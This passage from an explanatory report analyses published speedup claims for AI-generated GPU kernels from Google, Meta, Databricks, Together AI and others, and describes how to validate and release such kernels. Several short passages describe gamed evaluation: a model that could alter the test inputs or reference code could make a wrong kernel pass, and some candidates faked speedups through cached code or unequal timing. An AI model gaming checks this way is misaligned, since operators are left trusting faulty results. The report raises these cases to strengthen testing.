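Correctness was easy to check because the rule changes only how the kernel divides the work, not which products it adds up. A poor rule could make the kernel slow or prevent it from running, but it could cause wrong results only by exposing a bug already in the kernel, such as one in the handling of partly filled tiles. Tile sizes can affect the order of addition, so the last digits of the results may differ.

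### What a 1% cut in training time implies

Google reports that the faster kernel cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The formula from the first section, time saved = f(1 − 1/s), gives the share of training time f that the kernel took up before the change. If "23% faster" means a speedup of 1.23×, then

f = 0.01 ÷ (1 − 1/1.23) ≈ 0.053

The kernel therefore took up about 5% of the training time. If Google meant that the kernel's running time fell by 23%, the share is 4.3%. The 1% is also rounded, so the true share could be from about 3% to 8%.

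This kernel took up only about 5% of Gemini's training time, so speeding it up could not have saved more than that. Matrix multiplication usually takes a far larger share of a large model's training time, so other kernels probably do most of Gemini's matrix multiplication. A 1% saving is still valuable at Google's scale, since it shortens a 100-day training run by a day.

The white paper describes the 1% as "corresponding" to the kernel's speedup and gives no separate measurement of it. AlphaEvolve also produced a rule for assigning jobs to machines in data centres. Google measured the rule's effect across all its machines after deployment and found that it recovered 0.7% of their computing resources. A measurement like this is stronger evidence than a saving calculated from a kernel's speedup.

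Google did not compare the new rule's choices with the fastest tile size for each shape, found by timing every option. That comparison would show how much room for improvement remains. Google also did not test whether the kernel work needed the evolutionary search. The white paper's experiments that removed parts of the system used only mathematical problems.

### The FlashAttention result

Google's other kernel result concerns attention. *AVO* (2026) explains why attention needs a specialised kernel. A simple version compares each of N tokens with all the others and writes an N × N matrix of scores to memory. For 8,192 tokens in 16-bit numbers, the matrix takes 134 megabytes per attention head, more than twice the size of an H100's L2 cache. FlashAttention instead works through the scores in tiles. For each token, it keeps the largest score so far and a running total of the exponentials,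 rescaling the total when a larger score appears. Because it never stores the full matrix, its speed is limited by arithmetic instead of memory bandwidth.

Google's version begins as a kernel written in Pallas, an extension of Google's machine-learning library JAX. The XLA compiler translates the kernel into intermediate code, a form between the source code and the chip's instructions. AlphaEvolve edited this intermediate code directly. This was a hard test because XLA had already optimised the code, and XLA's developers intended the format for debugging, not editing. The search covered one configuration, from a widely used transformer model that answers requests on GPUs.

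The attention kernel became 32% faster (the announcement gives "up to 32.5%"), and the code that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs became 15% faster. The white paper does not give how much of the running time each part took. If the kernel took 80%, the whole module became about 1.28× as fast.

The baseline was XLA's unmodified code for the same kernel, so AlphaEvolve improved on the compiler but may not have beaten the best hand-written attention kernel. Costa and colleagues later achieved a similar gain over Triton's compiler with GPT-6 Astra, and their result has the same limit.

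These edits could change the results, so Google checked them more thoroughly than the tiling rule. The evaluator compared every candidate with the original code on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. Most generated kernels receive a weaker check, although the white paper does not include the experts' argument or define "correct" for floating-point arithmetic. Google says compilers could adopt the improvements but does not report deploying them.

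### What Google has reported since

In May 2026, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) called the system a core part of Google's infrastructure. It reports that AlphaEvolve found better rules for managing caches in two days, compared with months of work by people, and that one of its circuit designs went into the next generation of TPUs. A new rule also reduced the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage by 20%. None of these results is a kernel speedup. Google Cloud, which markets AlphaEvolve to businesses, also cites the 23% and 1% figures from 2025.

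The 2026 update includes larger speedups from customers. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest transformer models, and Schrödinger, which makes chemistry software, trained and ran models of the forces between atoms about 4× faster. Google does not explain what changed in either case. The quality of Klarna's model also improved, which a kernel that computes the same function would not cause, so at least part of Klarna's gain probably came from changing the model or its training procedure.

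### How KernelEvolve searches

Meta's KernelEvolve writes whole kernels for the models that rank advertisements, to run on chips from NVIDIA, AMD and Meta. Meta described it in a paper in December 2025 and in an engineering blog post in April 2026.

*KernelEvolve* describes a search tree in which each node is a kernel. A kernel's score is its speedup over PyTorch's compiled version, or zero if it fails a test. The system can search by always continuing from the best kernel, by using Monte Carlo tree search, or by maintaining a population of kernels, as AlphaEvolve does. In tests on simple operations, it made ten independent attempts, then 40 more using feedback. The search for one production convolution ran for 300 steps.

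According to the April post, before the model writes a new kernel, it can be given the history of that kernel's parent, its siblings, both or neither. Starting with no history lets the search escape a design that has stopped improving.

Before each attempt, the system also retrieves documents from a collection of more than 100. Some contain general advice, some describe a particular chip, and some list rules, such as a ban on wrapping an existing library call. An agent chooses documents based on the latest test results. For example, if the profiler shows that memory bandwidth limits a kernel on an H100, the agent retrieves the pages on shared memory and on the H100's unit for bulk data transfers. The system can also start from a good kernel that an earlier search found for a similar operation. This saves work but could carry over a mistake that the earlier tests missed.

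Several tools evaluate each candidate. TritonBench compares the kernel's output and speed with PyTorch's. PyTorch's profiler shows launch overhead and time spent waiting for the CPU, while NVIDIA's kernel profiler measures memory throughput and how fully the kernel occupies the chip. Proton times individual instructions within the kernel. An ordinary program generates the scripts that run these tools, so the model does not have to write a test harness. However, each candidate file contains the kernel, a PyTorch version and a function that generates test inputs. A model that could change the last two could make a wrong kernel pass, so anyone who copies this design should supply them independently.

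Meta runs the tests on a separate pool of chips. When each agent had its own chip, it held the chip for 8 to 12 minutes per candidate, and for most of that time the language model was still writing. Meta also prepares the compilers and other software in advance, which cuts a test's start-up time from at least ten minutes to seconds.

### Kernels for a chip that public models have not seen

Meta's chip, MTIA, is a good test of whether documents can replace training data. Its design is proprietary, so public models have been trained on little or no code for it. The paper describes the MTIA 2i version, which has a grid of 64 processing elements, each with two small processor cores and several specialised units. Neighbouring elements can pass data to one another, so if every element in a row needs the same weights, one can read them from memory and pass them along.

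Meta programs its MTIA chip in an extended version of Triton. Without the documents that describe the extensions, models write ordinary GPU code, which either does not compile or gives wrong results. The extensions include functions that look up the results of operations such as GELU in a table instead of calculating them, which is faster but may be less accurate. When a kernel fails, the agent can also inspect the C++ code that MTIA's compiler produces, edit it and run it again within seconds.

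On a new chip, a generated kernel may be valuable simply because it fills a gap in the operations the chip supports. One of Meta's data-preparation steps, MapId, converts identifiers such as page numbers into consecutive integers. Meta's MTIA 2i chip lacked five of the PyTorch operations that MapId needs, so PyTorch sent that work to the CPU. The generated kernel does everything on the chip. It was 4.07× as fast as PyTorch on a batch of 50,000 but only 0.78× as fast on a batch of 2,000, where launch overhead dominated. On the newer MTIA v3, which supports more of the operations, the kernel was at best 1.36× as fast as PyTorch, and only 0.80× as fast on the batch of 50,000. Most of the large speedup on the older chip therefore seems to come from avoiding the CPU.

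### Headline speedups and production conditions

The paper reports speedups of up to 17× for single kernels, but some of the headline figures come from conditions that favour the generated code. The clearest example is the 9.8× speedup for a kernel that shortens each user's list of past events to a maximum length. In that test, users had 200 events and the limit was also 200, so the kernel had nothing to remove. When it cut the lists to 100 events, the speedup was 1.4× with five features per event and 2.0× with 32. With one feature, it took 0.313 milliseconds compared with PyTorch's 0.148, so it ran at 0.47× PyTorch's speed, although the paper's table lists this as 1.0×. The PyTorch baseline handles the features one after another, so some of the gain comes from processing them together. In an end-to-end production test, the speedup was 2×.

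A fused kernel for one part of InterFormer, a ranking model, has a reported speedup of 2.5×, but speedups that high occurred only at batch sizes of up to 256. Meta runs the model with a batch size of 1,024, where the speedup was between 1.2× and 1.4×.

Meta's tests of a one-dimensional convolution are more informative because they use two baselines. The first is PyTorch's one-dimensional convolution, which spends time rearranging data in memory. The second is PyTorch's faster two-dimensional convolution, which programmers often use to avoid some of this rearranging by treating the input as a flat image. The table gives the speedups in FP16 for the shape that Meta uses in production.

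| Chip | Against one-dimensional version | Against two-dimensional version |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 | 1.77× | 1.35× |
| NVIDIA H100 | 2.30× | 1.62× |
| AMD MI300 | 1.75× | 1.25× |
| AMD MI350 | 2.54× | 1.06× |
| Meta MTIA v3 | 6.54× | 4.71× |

On the MI350, nearly all of the gain disappears when the kernel is compared with the better baseline. The 1.62× speedup on the H100 is impressive because NVIDIA's library is mature. The largest gains are on MTIA, which has the least developed libraries of the five chips.

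Meta tuned the convolution kernel for its production shape, and it performs poorly on some others. On the largest shape tested, it ran on the H100 at 0.49× the speed of the two-dimensional version. Meta therefore keeps the library versions and uses them where the generated kernel is slower. This fallback makes specialised kernels practical, but a kernel's best speedup applies to only some calls.

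### More inference and training throughput

The April post also gives figures for whole models. Meta reports that KernelEvolve raised inference throughput by more than 60% for its Andromeda advertising model on NVIDIA GPUs, compared with a reasonably strong baseline that already used torch.compile and vendor libraries. Meta also reports that the system raised training throughput by more than 25% for another advertising model on MTIA chips, but does not describe the baseline.

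Throughput is the amount of work done per second. Serving 60% more requests per second means each request takes 37.5% less GPU time, so 63 GPUs can do the work of 100. For training, 25% more throughput shortens a run by 20%.

If kernel time alone limited throughput, the whole-program formula gives the share of running time that the replaced kernels must have taken up. For Andromeda, that share is at least 37.5%, even if the new kernels took no time at all, and 75% if the average speedup was 2×. For the MTIA model, it is 40% with a 2× speedup. These shares are far larger than the 5% for Google's kernel. They are plausible if Meta replaced many kernels, including the slowest, but changes such as a larger batch size or fewer waits for the CPU could also have contributed, and Meta does not give a breakdown.

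The whole-model figures are more useful to Meta than the 17× figure for one kernel, because they measure how much capacity it gains. But Meta chose which two of the more than a thousand models it runs to report, so the typical gain is probably smaller.

### "Bitwise accuracy" and the KernelBench result

The post and the paper differ on what Meta counts as a correct kernel. According to the post, the tests check for "bitwise accuracy against reference implementations", which would require every bit of the output to match. The paper describes a comparison with PyTorch's `allclose` function, which accepts differences within a tolerance that depends on the number format. For the convolution, the absolute tolerance was 0.0001 and the relative tolerance was 0.0005. If the reference value is 1, an FP32 output can be off by 0.0006 and still pass. There are about 5,000 FP32 numbers between 1 and 1.0006.

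The paper's description is far more plausible for most of these kernels, because rounding would usually prevent even a correct convolution from matching PyTorch bit for bit. Exact equality makes sense for a kernel such as MapId, whose outputs are whole numbers. Meta may use an exact test for those kernels, or the phrase in the post may be imprecise. Either way, the post is weak evidence that KernelEvolve's floating-point kernels reproduce PyTorch's results exactly.

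The paper and the post also differ on KernelBench. Both report a 100% pass rate on the 250 tasks. The paper presents this as evidence that the kernels are numerically correct, but the post adds that they are all faster than the PyTorch reference. That would be remarkable, since even CUDA Agent did not beat eager mode on every task.

Some of the paper's other results make the stronger claim harder to accept without published timings. Meta had KernelEvolve write 160 basic PyTorch operations for three types of chip, and all 480 versions passed the correctness test. The paper shows the search's progress on six of them. The cosine kernel reached 3.05× PyTorch's speed, but addition reached only 0.70×, and division and a maximum operation stayed close to 1×. These operations are not KernelBench tasks, but the results show that the search does not always beat PyTorch on simple work.

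The 100% correctness figure is also only as reliable as KernelBench's tests, whose weaknesses the earlier sections described.

### Other developers

Two results from the section on search come close to production use. Together AI reported a best-case gain for a whole service, and Ye and colleagues ran the Kimi Delta Attention kernel in a complete serving system. In both cases the developers measured their own work. OpenAI's coding agent has edited the company's kernels, as its change to Triton showed, but this is not evidence of a speedup.

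AI developers also test how well a model writes kernels before releasing it. Anthropic's system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 4.5 includes a kernels task in a suite of AI research tests, alongside tasks such as training a language model and writing a compiler. A high score on such a task shows what the model can do in a controlled setting, but not that the developer uses the resulting kernels.

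By 2026 Anthropic's cards gave more attention to other measures. The June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 names one task in its section on AI research tasks, a repeat of the language-model training test. The September *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has sections on how much the models speed up Anthropic's own research. A measure of that speedup could include the value of generated kernels but would not isolate it.

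The June card also describes safeguards against Fable 5 helping competitors build frontier language models. Its examples include distributed training systems and AI chip design but not kernel writing, though a request for a training kernel could plausibly trigger the safeguards. In Anthropic's apps, an Opus model then answers instead, and the user is notified. Teams comparing models should therefore record which one wrote each kernel.

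### Which figures outsiders can check

Google and Meta measured all of their own figures. The table shows how much of each result other people could test.

| Result | Baseline | Deployed? | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google: tiling rule, 23% on the kernel and 1% of training time | Rule written by experts | Yes | No. The kernel, input shapes and training runs are internal |
| Google: FlashAttention, 32% | XLA's unmodified code | Not reported | No. Google describes the model only in general terms |
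| Meta: over 60% more inference throughput | torch.compile and vendor libraries | Yes, according to Meta | No. The model and its traffic are internal |
| Meta: over 25% more training throughput | Not described | Yes, according to Meta | No. The chip is also proprietary |
| Meta: convolution, 1.62× on an H100 | Two-dimensional version from NVIDIA's library | Tuned for a production shape | Yes. The paper includes the kernel, both baselines and the test scripts |

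Meta's figure for the convolution is its least impressive and the easiest to trust, since anyone with an H100 can run the published code. Google also made some of AlphaEvolve's results checkable. It released the new matrix-multiplication algorithms, which anyone can verify with algebra, and printed the data-centre scheduling rule in the white paper. It published only the results for the tiling rule.

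A company that deploys a kernel has good reason to measure it properly, because a false speedup would cost it money. This makes Google's 1% and Meta's 60% more credible than an untested benchmark record of the same size. But a company can still publish only its best cases or describe them loosely, as Meta did with "bitwise accuracy".

When Google announced AlphaEvolve, it had not made the system available to outside researchers, as Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science* noted. Google Cloud customers can now test it on their own kernels against their own baselines, which would be more informative for a potential user than repeating the Gemini measurement.

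## Admitting a generated kernel to a production system

A kernel that has passed its tests still has to work inside a program whose traffic, memory limits and other kernels were absent from the search that produced the kernel. Developers have documented parts of a release procedure, and known failures suggest the remaining steps.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Replay recorded production inputs | Documented |
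| 2. Test the whole model's output quality, speed and peak memory | Documented for quality and speed, inferred for memory |
| 3. Restrict the kernel to validated inputs and keep a fallback | Documented |
| 4. Have an engineer review the change | Documented, except for what the engineer checks |
| 5. Start with a small share of the traffic | Inferred |
| 6. Monitor the kernel and keep a way back | Documented for regression tests, inferred for live monitoring and rollback |

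### Replaying real inputs and testing the whole model

Kernel Forge, the system of Brodsky and colleagues, tests kernels on calls recorded from the model itself. Each record includes the call's arguments, shapes, formats, layouts, and input and output values, so the system can repeat the call. Calls that differ in anything other than input and output values count as separate variants. A kernel for one variant must reproduce the outputs that PyTorch gave. Real values matter because they can contain offsets and outliers that random test inputs lack. Brodsky and colleagues describe this check as a filter for the observed workload, not a proof of correctness.

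The team should withhold some of the recordings from the search, just as Google held back half of its matrix shapes. It should also protect the recordings like any other user data, because a language model's intermediate values can reveal the text that produced them.

The next step is to run the whole model. AMD's *GEAK v4* describes an agent that can optimise a live vLLM or SGLang serving system and check the result there. To check output quality, developers usually rerun a standard test. SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Qwen3.5 397B-A17B Inference* lists one kernel change that left the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, within 0.001 of its previous value. Such a test can expose a badly broken kernel but can easily miss a fault that affects only rare inputs.

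Peak memory also needs a limit, because a serving system uses its spare memory to hold the intermediate results of requests in progress. Suppose a GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory and the model's weights take 60. If a new kernel keeps a 5-gigabyte rearranged copy of some weights, the space for requests shrinks from 20 gigabytes to 15, and the GPU can handle a quarter fewer requests at once. The service could then lose throughput even though the kernel is faster.

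### Guards and fallbacks

A guard is a check that runs before a kernel to determine whether to use it. Kernel Forge uses a generated kernel only if it fits the current call, matched the recorded outputs, and was faster than eager PyTorch on the same variant. Otherwise, the system falls back to PyTorch. It also labels each path as generated CUDA, a wrapper around a library, or a fallback, so that nobody credits the model with a library's speed.

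A generated kernel that is slower than the library on average can still be useful if a guard restricts it to the shapes on which it is faster. Suppose 70% of calls have small batches, for which the generated kernel takes 6 microseconds and the library takes 10. For the other 30%, the generated kernel takes 30 microseconds and the library takes 20. Used for every call, the generated kernel averages 13.2 microseconds, compared with 13 for the library. If a guard sends it only the small batches, the average falls to 10.2 microseconds, a 1.27× speedup over the library alone. This calculation depends on how often each shape occurs in production, so the recordings should include those counts.

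Checking shapes, formats and strides takes little time because the CPU already has this information. But to confirm that all inputs are positive, for example, a guard would need to read them on the GPU and wait for the result, which could take longer than running a short kernel. A kernel that is correct only for certain values is therefore a poor candidate for release, unless something else in the program guarantees those values.

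### Review, rollout and rollback

Human reviewers can't reliably find a wrong index or a missing barrier by reading low-level GPU code. Their time is probably better spent on what the tests don't check: whether the specification matches what the program needs, whether lower precision is acceptable, and whether the guard allows only inputs that the team tested.

A limited rollout can expose faults that depend on timing or rare inputs. If a fault affects one request in 10,000, it has a 95% chance of occurring at least once in about 30,000 requests. But it may go unnoticed, because a wrong number rarely causes a crash. A safer first stage is a shadow test, in which the program runs both kernels on a sample of calls, compares their outputs and uses only the old kernel's result. The new kernel should write to separate memory, or it could corrupt data that the old one needs.

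Useful signals to monitor after release include NaN counts, response times, memory use and the share of calls that reach the fallback. If that share rises from 10% to 60% because users start sending longer texts, the service loses most of the speedup without any error message. The old kernel should stay in the program so that operators can switch back to it quickly, without a new build.

### Databricks' specialised kernels

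Proteus, a system Databricks described in September 2026, writes separate kernels for the shapes that occur at run time. Most serving systems use one general kernel for many shapes, although the batch size keeps changing.

Databricks found that its measurements were unreliable, after initially treating the search as the hard part. In tests on rotary position embeddings, which encode each token's position in the text for use in attention, one candidate appeared to take less time because it reused compiled code from an earlier attempt. Another replayed its launches as a CUDA graph, while the baseline launched them one by one. A third performed well on the visible input sizes but badly on hidden ones.

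Proteus now clears leftover compiled code and times the generated kernel and the baseline the same way, using several timers when a result needs cross-checking. It compares outputs with a reference that the agent does not control, keeps some tests hidden, and times each winning kernel again before building on it. It also flags speedups that would exceed the chip's physical limits. Databricks reports that checking has become the bottleneck, because agents can write drafts in parallel but each draft needs repeated, isolated runs on real GPUs.

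The company's worked example is a kernel for the language model Qwen 3.5 122B, running on a B200. The kernel updates the running state of Gated DeltaNet, a form of attention whose state stays the same size regardless of text length. The existing kernel took 0.025 milliseconds. The first generated version was correct but slower, so Proteus kept it only as a starting point. It then split the search by shape. One branch reached a 1.5× speedup for a single request, and another reached a lowest time of 0.018 milliseconds and a best speedup of 1.6× for a batch of four. A later attempt to switch from Triton to C++ did not produce a better kernel. Databricks considers the batch-of-four kernel safe only for that shape.

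Databricks' headline gain is 1.8× to 5.2× over the best implementations in vLLM. Even the best result in the example is below that range, and Databricks does not explain why. The range may come from other kernels in the same part of the model.

All of this validation covers only individual kernels. Databricks reports no speedup for the whole model and no test of the model's output quality. If a model took 10 milliseconds per token and called the example kernel 40 times per token, saving 0.007 milliseconds per call would cut the total by 0.28 milliseconds, or 2.8%. Proteus therefore explains well how to decide which kernels to test in the full system, but gives little evidence of what users gain.

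### Together AI's compiler

Together AI works on whole models. Its *Polymorphic Inference* presents the company's compiler, launched on 4 November 2026, as a way to keep services tuned while models, traffic and chips change. According to Cross, its agents can evaluate hundreds of candidates in one run, and the company aims to raise throughput within 24 hours of a new open model's release.

At Together AI, an engineer must approve every change before it reaches production, however well the agents did in testing. Cross says the rule exists because a bug this close to the hardware can take down the service. The company has not published what its reviewers check, so outsiders cannot tell how well the rule protects the service. The 24-hour target also leaves little time for a slow rollout.

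The best-case gain of 3.7× in tokens per GPU comes from Together AI's own benchmarks. The company's *Last year we built megakernels. This year we deleted them* reports a result with a clearer baseline, megakernels hand-written by the company's experts. The small model Llama 3.2 1B ran at 2,118 tokens per second on a B200, compared with 1,649 for the hand-written megakernels, a speedup of 1.28×.

The result is physically plausible. If the test served one user with 16-bit weights, each token required reading about 2.5 gigabytes, which takes a B200 at least 0.31 milliseconds. At 2,118 tokens per second, each token takes 0.47 milliseconds. Under those conditions, any further speedup would be limited to about 1.5× without smaller weights or a method that produces several tokens per pass.

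### Why isolated gains shrink

A much faster kernel can raise total throughput only slightly, as shown by the change that SemiAnalysis lists with the GSM8K score. The change added a kernel from AMD's library to SGLang to choose which of a model's 512 expert networks should process each token. The kernel alone ran 1.31× to 6.29× as fast as the old one, depending on the number of tokens, but total throughput rose by only 1.9%.

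Amdahl's law explains this. Throughput of 1.019× means each token takes 1.9% less time. If the kernel's speedup in that test was 6.29×, the old kernel took 2.2% of the running time, and if the speedup was 1.31×, it took 7.9%. Profiling the complete program with tools like those in *KernelEvolve* would measure this share before anyone optimised the kernel.

Sometimes the bottleneck is outside the kernels. Cursor's *Mixture of Kittens* reports that after the coding company wrote faster kernels for the arithmetic in its mixture-of-experts layers, communication between GPUs became the limiting factor. The company then redesigned the layer so that one kernel handles both the arithmetic and the communication.

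The broadest evidence comes from *KernelOPT* (Poddar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026), a Red Hat system that replaces kernels inside programs compiled with torch.compile. The system reported speedups for the individual kernels in 126 of KernelBench's 250 tasks. In 37 of those, at least one kernel was more than 1.03× as fast in isolation, but the complete program did not improve by that much. The program stayed within 3% of the baseline in 21 cases and was slow enough to be rejected in 16. One kernel had a 30.75× speedup in isolation, but the program containing it ran at 0.994× its baseline speed.

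Poddar and colleagues suggest launch overhead, memory layout changes and different launch settings as causes of the lost speedup, but did not measure their effects. In some cases the isolated baseline also differed. It could be another generated kernel, which might be much slower than the code torch.compile would have used, so part of the lost speedup may have existed only relative to a slow baseline.

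With rejected programs counted as 1×, the geometric mean speedup over torch.compile across all tasks was 1.40× for single operations, 1.15× for short sequences and 1.07× for whole networks. The medians were 1.01×, 1.00× and 1.00×, and only 11 of the 50 networks improved by more than 3%. Some of the speedup came from lower precision. The three means fall to 1.14×, 1.07× and 1.04× if we also count as 1× the 17 tasks whose kernels used or may have used lower precision.

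The search on whole networks took about 730 GPU-hours, or 66 for each of the 11 networks that improved. Those 11 had a mean speedup of 1.37×, which cuts running time by 27%. Leaving aside model fees, such a network would need to do about 250 hours of work on one GPU to save as much GPU time as its share of the search took. A service that runs all day on many GPUs would reach that point quickly, but a research script might never reach it.

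Writing a fast kernel is also only part of changing a serving system. *ISO-Bench* (Nangia, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) took 54 tasks from performance improvements that the vLLM and SGLang projects had accepted. Each agent received the code and a description of the bottleneck, and had to write a change that the benchmark compared with the human expert's. Agents often found the right bottleneck but failed to produce a working solution. No agent was best on both codebases, and agents built on the same model differed substantially in performance, so the software around the model mattered too. The study dates from February 2026, and current models would probably do better. It shows why a good kernel may never reach the program, though it does not measure how much an isolated speedup shrinks within the full program.

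### Gaps in a release check

Anyone who builds a release system could repeat the weaknesses in KernelOPT's checks. KernelOPT first runs each kernel, then compares its output with a reference on several random inputs. It then compares the complete model with the eager version and times the model.

The model comparison starts with a tolerance of 0.0001. If the model fails, the system computes an FP64 reference and in most cases accepts an error of up to 0.005 or ten times the eager model's error, whichever is larger. By this rule alone, a model that returned only zeros could pass if every correct output was below 0.005. If the system cannot recreate the inputs, it may check only the number, shape and format of the outputs and look for invalid or nearly constant values. A release system should treat a pass on these limited checks as a failed test, or at least record which check the kernel passed.

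The timing rule lets each replacement slow the current model by up to 3%. Ten replacements in a row could each pass and together make the model 34% slower. KernelOPT guards against this by making a final comparison with torch.compile.

Poddar and colleagues also found that the saved code did not always match the result. In three tasks, the system recorded a fallback to torch.compile, but the saved file still contained the generated kernels. One of those programs took 2.668 milliseconds, compared with 2.466 for the baseline. Elsewhere in the system, the search saves kernels under names cut to 30 characters, but the program that assembles the model looks for names of up to 60 and uses the unoptimised version when it finds no match. A simple safeguard is to fingerprint the file that passed the tests and refuse to deploy any other.

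### Kernels for training

Most published speedups are for forward passes. PyTorch's *KernelAgent*, for example, reports an average speedup of 1.56× over torch.compile on KernelBench's Level 1, which does not test gradients. A training kernel needs the gradient tests described earlier and tests over many training steps, because an error too small to matter in one step can accumulate.

A kernel that updates a model's weights might store them in BF16 when the original kept an FP32 copy. If a weight is 1.0 and each step should add 0.001, the kernel rounds every result back to 1.0, because the next BF16 number above 1.0 is about 1.008. A one-step test with a tolerance of 0.01 passes, since the error is only 0.001. After 1,000 steps, the weight should be 2.0 but is still 1.0.

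Less extreme biases also add up. Over T steps, the total random rounding error grows roughly in proportion to √T, while the total error from a constant bias grows in proportion to T. If the bias is one tenth the size of the typical random error per step, its total after 100,000 steps would be about 32 times the total random error. This estimate overstates the drift in real training, because later gradients can correct some of it.

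Averaging the signed errors against an FP64 reference can reveal a bias. If a million errors are independent and unbiased, their average should lie within about 0.3% of their standard deviation from zero, so a bias of 1% of the standard deviation would stand out. Ordinary tolerance checks would miss it because they ignore the sign.

Reproducibility makes such faults easier to trace. Cursor's fused kernel is fully deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same bits. Cursor uses it to train its Composer model on tens of thousands of GPUs. If every other part of a training run is deterministic too, engineers can restart from a saved copy of the model and expect identical numbers. Any difference then points to changed code, changed data or faulty hardware. A deterministic kernel can still be inaccurate, because it can repeat the same error every time.

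The last test compares loss curves, which plot the model's error during training, from a run with the old kernel and a run with the new one. Both runs should start from the same saved model and use the same data in the same order. In the first steps, the losses and gradients should be nearly identical. Later they drift apart even when both kernels are correct, because training amplifies rounding differences, so the team needs several runs with the old kernel to measure the normal spread. If those runs end at losses of 2.306, 2.310 and 2.314, a loss of 2.312 with the new kernel is within that spread, but the team should investigate a loss of 2.325.

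These long-run tests are inferred from how errors behave, not taken from a procedure published by a developer of generated kernels. When rolling back a faulty kernel in a service, switching to the old kernel fixes the next answer. In training, the faulty updates remain in the weights, so the team must also restore a copy of the weights saved before the kernel was introduced.

### Has a generated kernel caused a production fault?

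There appears to be no public report of a production fault caused by an AI-generated kernel. Sakana's faulty kernels undermined a research claim, and Wafer's engineers caught theirs during testing.

The lack of reported failures from generated kernels is weak evidence that they are safe. Companies seldom publish the causes of small failures, and a slightly wrong kernel may only make a model a little worse, which nobody would trace to the kernel. Past bugs in Liger, Unsloth and vLLM show that wrong kernels do reach widely used software. Generated kernels can fail in the same ways, so the lack of reports doesn't justify skipping any of the admission steps.

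### Ownership and fresh validation

Someone has to be responsible for a generated kernel, and the natural owner is the team whose service uses it, with a named engineer who can disable it. Having an engineer approve the kernel, as Together AI does, establishes who accepted the code, but that engineer may not be able to repair it.

Sul and Ré could not keep the design of their 2025 megakernel in their heads, and even with an abstraction layer they spent a couple of months debugging race conditions and deadlocks. If agents build a megakernel without such a layer and it fails in production, its owners will probably need an agent to diagnose the failure and tests to confirm the repair.

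The specification, recorded inputs and tests are worth more over time than the code, because a later model can rewrite the code. Kernel Forge stores the source with its validation status, timings and labels. Databricks also values the full history of a search, including the failures, because the history records the shape on which each gain was measured.

A shared library is another way to spread the work. *TLX.ops* (Simpson, 2026) describes one from Meta and AMD that tests kernels for correctness, speed and compile time on shapes from real workloads. The developers update those shapes as the workloads change and use them to detect regressions. They also plan to keep the source code's structure consistent so that agents can modify it.

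Any change to the hardware or software a kernel runs on, or to the code around it, can invalidate earlier test results. There is no published rule for when to retest, but past cases suggest the following triggers.

| Change | What can go wrong | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Driver or other GPU software | A kernel stops launching, as Wafer's did, or its timing exposes a race | Correctness, repeated runs, speed |
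| Compiler | Different instructions change the rounding or the speed, as with OpenAI's change to Triton | Numerical tests, whole-model quality, speed |
| PyTorch or a vendor library | The baseline becomes faster than the generated kernel | Speed against the new baseline |
| Model weights or architecture | Values or shapes move outside the tested range | Replay of new recordings, output quality |
| Traffic | More calls reach the fallback | Shape counts, speed |
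| Chip | Memory limits, instructions and the best design change | Everything, including the search |

Specialisation multiplies this work. Ten operations with twelve batch sizes each, on three types of chip, make 360 kernels. If each validation takes ten minutes on a GPU, revalidating them all after a compiler update takes 60 GPU-hours, before any whole-model tests. A large service can spare that much GPU time, but it is a good reason to delete kernels that have lost their advantage.
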